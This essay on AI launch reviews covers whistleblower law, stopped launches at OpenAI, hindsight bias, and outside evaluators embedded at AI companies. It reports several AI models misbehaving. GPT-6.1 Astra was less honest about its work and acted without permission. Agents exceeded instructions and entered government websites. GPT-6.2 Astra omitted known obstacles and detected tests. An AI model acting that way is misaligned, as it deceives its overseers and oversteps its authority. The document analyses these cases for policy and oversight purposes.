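Twenty Democratic members of the House wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about an earlier warning. They said two employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, since Constantin was reporting the lawmakers' letter, which relied on The New York Times. If it is accurate, the two employees identified the right danger and told the right people, but executives put the schedule first.

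### What the law protects in late 2026

Ordinary American whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer is breaking the law. But many of the risks that worry AI staff are still legal, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made the same complaint in a 2024 open letter. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, though no law required it to.

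Congress has not passed any of the bills that would protect AI staff who report serious dangers even where nobody has broken a law, including the AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025. In mid-September it had no timetable for a vote on any of three prominent AI safety bills, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

California went further with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, which forbids developers of the most powerful models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Late amendments narrowed the group of employees covered (Winshell 2025, *California AI Law Created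 Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). This provision now protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which excludes contractors and most other engineers.

The law would have done little for the people in these cases. A chatbot that flatters its users or draws medieval kings inaccurately doesn't meet the definition of a catastrophe, nor does a tool that undresses people in photographs, however many it harms. Shane Jones would have been excluded both by his job, since he worked on something else, and by his complaint, which was about offensive pictures. Korbak and Balesni had the kind of job the law covers. But it protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the power to deal with the problem, and METR and Redwood are none of these.

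Europe's rules are broader in one respect. Under the AI Act's timetable, the EU's whistleblower directive has, since 2 August 2026, protected people who report violations of the Act. That protection still depends on having a violation to report.

Even an employee the law covers has to show that their report contributed to the firing. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky launch and raising worries about children. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. California's law eases the burden somewhat. Once the employee shows that the report contributed, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway.

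The same law requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous channel for such reports and to give each person who makes one monthly updates on what the company is doing about it, but it does not require them to delay the launch.

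## Launches that were stopped, and the effect of hindsight

Companies sometimes stop a launch without an order from a court or regulator. OpenAI stopped two in 2026, first an erotic mode for ChatGPT and then a new version of its most advanced model. Someone who studies only failures can't tell whether the reviews of stopped launches looked different, or how often the people who object turn out to be wrong.

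### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would let adults use it for erotica. He explained that the company wanted to "treat adult users like adults", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that he had not told his staff beforehand. Hours before the announcement, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight researchers and other experts to advise it on wellbeing.

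OpenAI briefed the council in January 2026, and all eight members objected. They argued that people could become emotionally dependent on an erotic chatbot and that minors would find ways to use it. One of them, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". But the council could only advise, and OpenAI had already told its members that it planned to go ahead despite their concerns.

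A measurement supported the worry about minors. OpenAI relied on a program that estimates users' ages, and at one point it misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Around 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, so the program would have let in up to 12 million of them even if none tried to trick it. Halving the error rate would still leave up to 6 million. A stricter setting would catch more children, but it would also lock out more of the adults for whom OpenAI was building the feature. OpenAI told the Journal that the program performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. Both statements may be true, but by making them OpenAI conceded the advisers' point about minors.

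The Decoder reports that employees had other worries, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content. OpenAI was also struggling to allow erotica while reliably blocking scenes of child abuse or non-consensual sex.

OpenAI had planned to launch adult mode early in 2026 and postponed it several times. At the start of March it postponed the feature again, to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users", and said it was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had put it on hold indefinitely. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, investors thought the rewards too small for the risk, and employees doubted that the project fitted the company's mission. OpenAI now wanted to wait for long-term research on the effects of sexual chats. It had discussed scrapping the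 project but had not done so, and it is unclear whether it has decided since.

OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the advisers objected in January, so their objection alone did not stop it. It may have given investors and employees a better argument against it. The age check, the company's other priorities and the investors' doubts were all reasons to stop, and nobody outside OpenAI can say which was decisive.

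### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not release the new version. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

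*OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised the concerns during internal testing. Jain told Zeff that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse about pushing ahead without permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even if that might be unsafe. This tendency to overstep was closely related to the model's main selling point, its persistence, which also made it more useful.

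OpenAI did not publish the scores, but it had tests for faults of this kind. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists several that check whether the earlier model deceived users or ignored restrictions. If OpenAI ran them on both versions, its researchers could point to a decline in the scores. The people who tried the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 had no such test and could only say that it felt off.

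OpenAI kept its May 2025 promise to let deception block a launch when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But the model did badly on the measurements, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model measured well but its testers were uneasy. The public doesn't know who made the final decision, or whether anyone at OpenAI argued for releasing the model.

The company also had other reasons to hold back that month. It had just paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without authorisation. Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown, and cancelling a model was good evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's president was due at a White House event on AI and, as AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*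 (2026) noted, a day before the company's annual developer conference.

OpenAI probably also lost little by the delay. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had released two other GPT-6 models the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Jain's reasons may still have been true, but OpenAI gave up less than it would have by withholding its only new product of the year.

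Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, which measure whether a model behaves as its makers intend. But it was "more likely to omit known obstacles" when reporting its work, according to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That sounds like a milder form of the dishonesty that had helped to stop GPT-6.1. Perhaps GPT-6.1 was much worse, or perhaps OpenAI accepted in November a level of dishonesty it had refused in September. Outsiders would need the pass mark and the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra to tell.

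The same summary reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its scores predict its behaviour with users less accurately, and requiring a pass mark gives those users less protection.

### What the stopped launches had that the others lacked

The table compares the two stopped launches with four that went ahead over someone's doubts.

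| Launch | Result | Fault measured beforehand | Objectors outside the product team | Announced before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult mode | Stopped | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Stopped | Yes | Probably | Apparently not |
| Bard | Launched | No published figure | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o update | Launched | No | No | No |
| Meta's companions | Launched | Not known | Yes | Not known |
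| Grok's picture editor | Launched | One worker's estimate | Yes | Not known |

Measurement looks the most promising, because both stopped launches had a fault that somebody had counted or scored, so supporters could not dismiss it as a matter of taste. But one person who worked with Grok's image generator estimated that it complied with about 90% of requests to undress people, far worse than 12%, and the picture editor launched anyway.

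Having objectors outside the product team was clearly not enough by itself. Meta's heads of child safety and global safety did not report to the people building the companions, and they still lost the main argument. A public announcement doesn't make a launch unstoppable, since OpenAI shelved adult mode five months after Altman announced it. But he had not given a fixed date in front of an audience of developers, which may be harder to back out of.

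A written threshold should help, because people set it before they know which product it will delay. GPT-6 Astra is a clearer example than either of the stopped launches, since OpenAI has not published the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. OpenAI's safety rules define a "critical" level of hacking skill, roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. When OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra could reach this level, it slowed the release to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It then launched the model but limited its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The threshold delayed the launch and led to some restrictions, but did not stop it. A company can also lower a threshold under pressure, as Google's head of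 review proposed before Bard launched.

Two stopped launches are too few to show which of these four factors matters. Four yes-or-no factors can combine in 16 ways, and both launches come from one company in one year. In both cases, OpenAI also seems to have lost fairly little by waiting. That has nothing to do with the quality of the review, but by the calculation that favoured launching Bard, it could be enough to explain why OpenAI waited. Separating the causes would require comparing many launches with similar faults, some with a written threshold and some without, including launches that never became news.

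It is also uncertain whether stopping them was right. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, who agreed with the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but pointed out that we can't tell from the published information how likely the model was to cause harm. A launch that never happens has no victims and prompts no apology, but companies sometimes regret stopping it, as Google did after it refused to release LaMDA and then watched ChatGPT succeed.

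### How knowing the result changes the judgment

Readers of the earlier cases know from the first sentence that the launch went wrong, which the reviewers did not know when they approved it. Research on judgment suggests that this difference is hard to correct for.

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account described each side's strengths and was followed by four possible results. One group was not told how the war ended and put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average. A second group read the same account with an added sentence saying the British had won. This group was asked how likely each result had been, given the facts described, and put a British victory at 57%.

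Fischhoff told other groups that a different result had happened, and each time the result they had heard about seemed more likely to them. The estimated likelihood of a stalemate that ended in a peace settlement rose from 12% to 27%. Hearing a result also changed which facts in the account the students thought mattered. The effect persisted in further experiments, where he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result, or as other students who did not know it would answer.

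Fischhoff also studied memory that year, with Ruth Beyth. They asked students to predict what would happen on President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their predictions. The students tended to remember giving higher chances than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Employees who tell a reporter after a scandal that they saw it coming may sincerely be making the same mistake.

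Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies in 2004 and found that hindsight has a moderate average effect, about 0.4 of a standard deviation. It can still reverse a verdict. In 1995 Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked people about a city that had to decide whether to pay for a precaution against flooding. Of those who judged in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. Others read that the city had not paid and that a flood had followed, and 57% of them found it negligent. A judge's instruction warning them about hindsight made no clear difference.

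People also judge a decision by its result even when they have all the information the decision-maker had. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Jonathan Baron and John Hershey, 1988) named this outcome bias and demonstrated it in five studies. In one story, a 55-year-old man has chest pain that stops him from working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor decides to operate. Students rated this decision twice, once for a version in which the man lived and once for a version in which he died. The seven-point scale ran from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

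The students tended to rate the decisions as better when the patient did well, although the risk was 8% either way. In the other studies, people also thought a decision-maker more competent after a good result. Most of those asked said that results should not affect their ratings, but the results affected them anyway. In a replication with 692 people, published in 2023, ratings after good and bad results differed by about three quarters of a standard deviation, more than in the original study.

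Outcome bias probably affects how people remember the launches of late 2022. Like Galactica, ChatGPT invented facts. But few people now ask whether releasing it was reckless, though they probably would if it had collapsed in two days.

The speed of an outcry is also a poor measure of how obvious a fault was. If only one person in 10,000 would notice the fault, ten reviewers have a 0.1% chance of including such a person, while ten million users include about a thousand. The first few to post tell everyone else what to look for, so the public can condemn within hours a fault that ten careful reviewers would almost certainly have missed.

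### How many warnings are false alarms

Reporters usually investigate a launch after it fails. If they find an email predicting trouble, the company looks foolish. They rarely search the files of a launch that went well, and companies seldom announce that they stopped one, so the public mostly sees warnings that were overruled and proved right.

A hypothetical example shows how much hindsight can distort judgment. A company plans 1,000 launches, 20 of which would become public failures. Its staff warn in writing about 15 of those 20, and also about 98 of the 980 harmless ones.

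| | Someone warned | Nobody warned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Would be fine | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 113 | 887 | 1,000 |

If the company ignores every warning, only 15 of the 113 warnings will prove correct, so a manager who reads one faces a 13% chance that the launch will fail. The other 98 are false alarms. Reporters will eventually write about 20 failures and discover that staff had predicted three quarters of them. This sounds damning because the reporters have seen only the failures, in the top row, and not the false alarms.

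The warnings are still valuable, because a launch that drew a warning is more than 20 times as likely to fail as one that didn't. The best response depends on the costs. Suppose a failure costs $50 million and a harmless launch earns $20 million. Cancelling every launch that draws a warning would save $750 million in failures but lose $1.96 billion in earnings from harmless launches. Suppose instead that the company spends $1 million investigating each warning, and that this uncovers two thirds of the real faults in time to fix them. It would then spend $113 million and save $500 million. So even when most warnings are false alarms, the company should investigate them, though it should not cancel launches automatically.

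A manager should give a formal recommendation to block a launch much more weight than a remark that something feels off, even though both count as warnings in a newspaper story. If reviewers formally recommend blocking 6 of the 20 bad launches and only about 10 of the 980 harmless ones, their recommendation is right more than a third of the time.

Selection can also make a company look worse. If reviewers stop 10 of 20 bad launches, the public sees only the 10 they approved and concludes that the reviewers are useless.

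The real rates are unknown, because no AI company has published how many launches its staff objected to. OpenAI has had at least one possible false alarm. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It released the model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. Even this case is hard to judge, because the delay may have given other people time to prepare.

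### Which failures were foreseeable

A fairer test than whether a mistake seems obvious now is whether someone objected, before the launch, to the fault that later caused the trouble. Some cases meet this test better than others.

Meta's companions most clearly pass the test for hindsight, because the safety staff's objections are in messages written two years before the public learned of them. Grok's picture editor also passes, partly because consumer groups had complained about the image tool months earlier. Both sets of objections were recorded at the time, so they don't depend on anyone's memory.

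Google's staff also left a strong written record of objections to Bard, but the outcome was milder than some of them feared. For Bing Chat, users' forum posts are sufficient evidence of a warning. Galactica's makers published its weakness themselves, though no surviving document shows anyone arguing against the demo.

OpenAI admits that its testers felt uneasy about the GPT-4o update, which is some evidence that the problem was visible before launch. The more specific account of their complaints comes from employees speaking months later, so the research on how hindsight changes memory applies to it.

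Gemini's image generation does badly on this test. The best-supported objection from before its launch was about nearly the opposite problem, and the claim that someone warned about the actual problem relies on unnamed sources who spoke during the scandal. Tay fails the test because outsiders had warned only of the general danger. No earlier warning has surfaced about Muse Image or the Google Earth tool, but both are too recent for leaks or lawsuits to have revealed much.

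An objection written at the time isn't influenced by hindsight, but the objections that become public may still be unrepresentative. New Mexico's lawyers, for example, had no reason to file messages in which Meta's staff worried about products that turned out well. If Meta's safety staff had objected in the same tone to fifty other features, its executives would have had a better excuse for discounting their objections.

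The research on hindsight matters much less for some failures, however, because people objected to what the product was allowed to do, whatever its later effects. Whether a chatbot should be allowed to have "sensual" conversations with a child does not depend on how many children later come to harm. The approvers could read the sentence that allowed this, and Meta deleted it when a reporter asked, before the public had read it. The same goes for using a stranger's face without asking, since reviewers knew what the feature did even though they could not know how angry people would be.

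### Outsiders inside the companies

After OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that he welcomed the decision but that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Within two months, Anthropic and OpenAI had both given outsiders a closer view of their processes.

OpenAI has given independent groups early versions of its models since GPT-4, but these testers see mainly the model. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the evaluation group METR, describes broader access. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored those models. The companies had to approve any non-public information before METR could disclose it.

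On 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

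The companies described powers to inspect and publish, but neither announced a power to block a launch. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to stop what it is doing. METR has no such authority behind it. If its staff objected to a release, Anthropic could still go ahead before the report came out.

Outsiders can still change a product without a veto. SecureBio, a group that works on preventing biological disasters, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, about three weeks before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant with its outer filters off rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every such request in the test. The versions with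 full safeguards had refused these requests from the start, so the public may never have been at risk from this fault, but SecureBio's finding led OpenAI to repair a second layer of protection. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the launch, which would have left little time to fix a larger problem.

These groups mostly study dangerous abilities, deception and the inner workings of models, so unless their scope is wider, nobody will ask them about a tagging function or an erotic chatbot. But an assessor with an employee's access may be able to count the objections to launches that went well and the launches that the company quietly stopped, which reporters and courts can't do. The assessor could then publish how often the company's reviewers are right.
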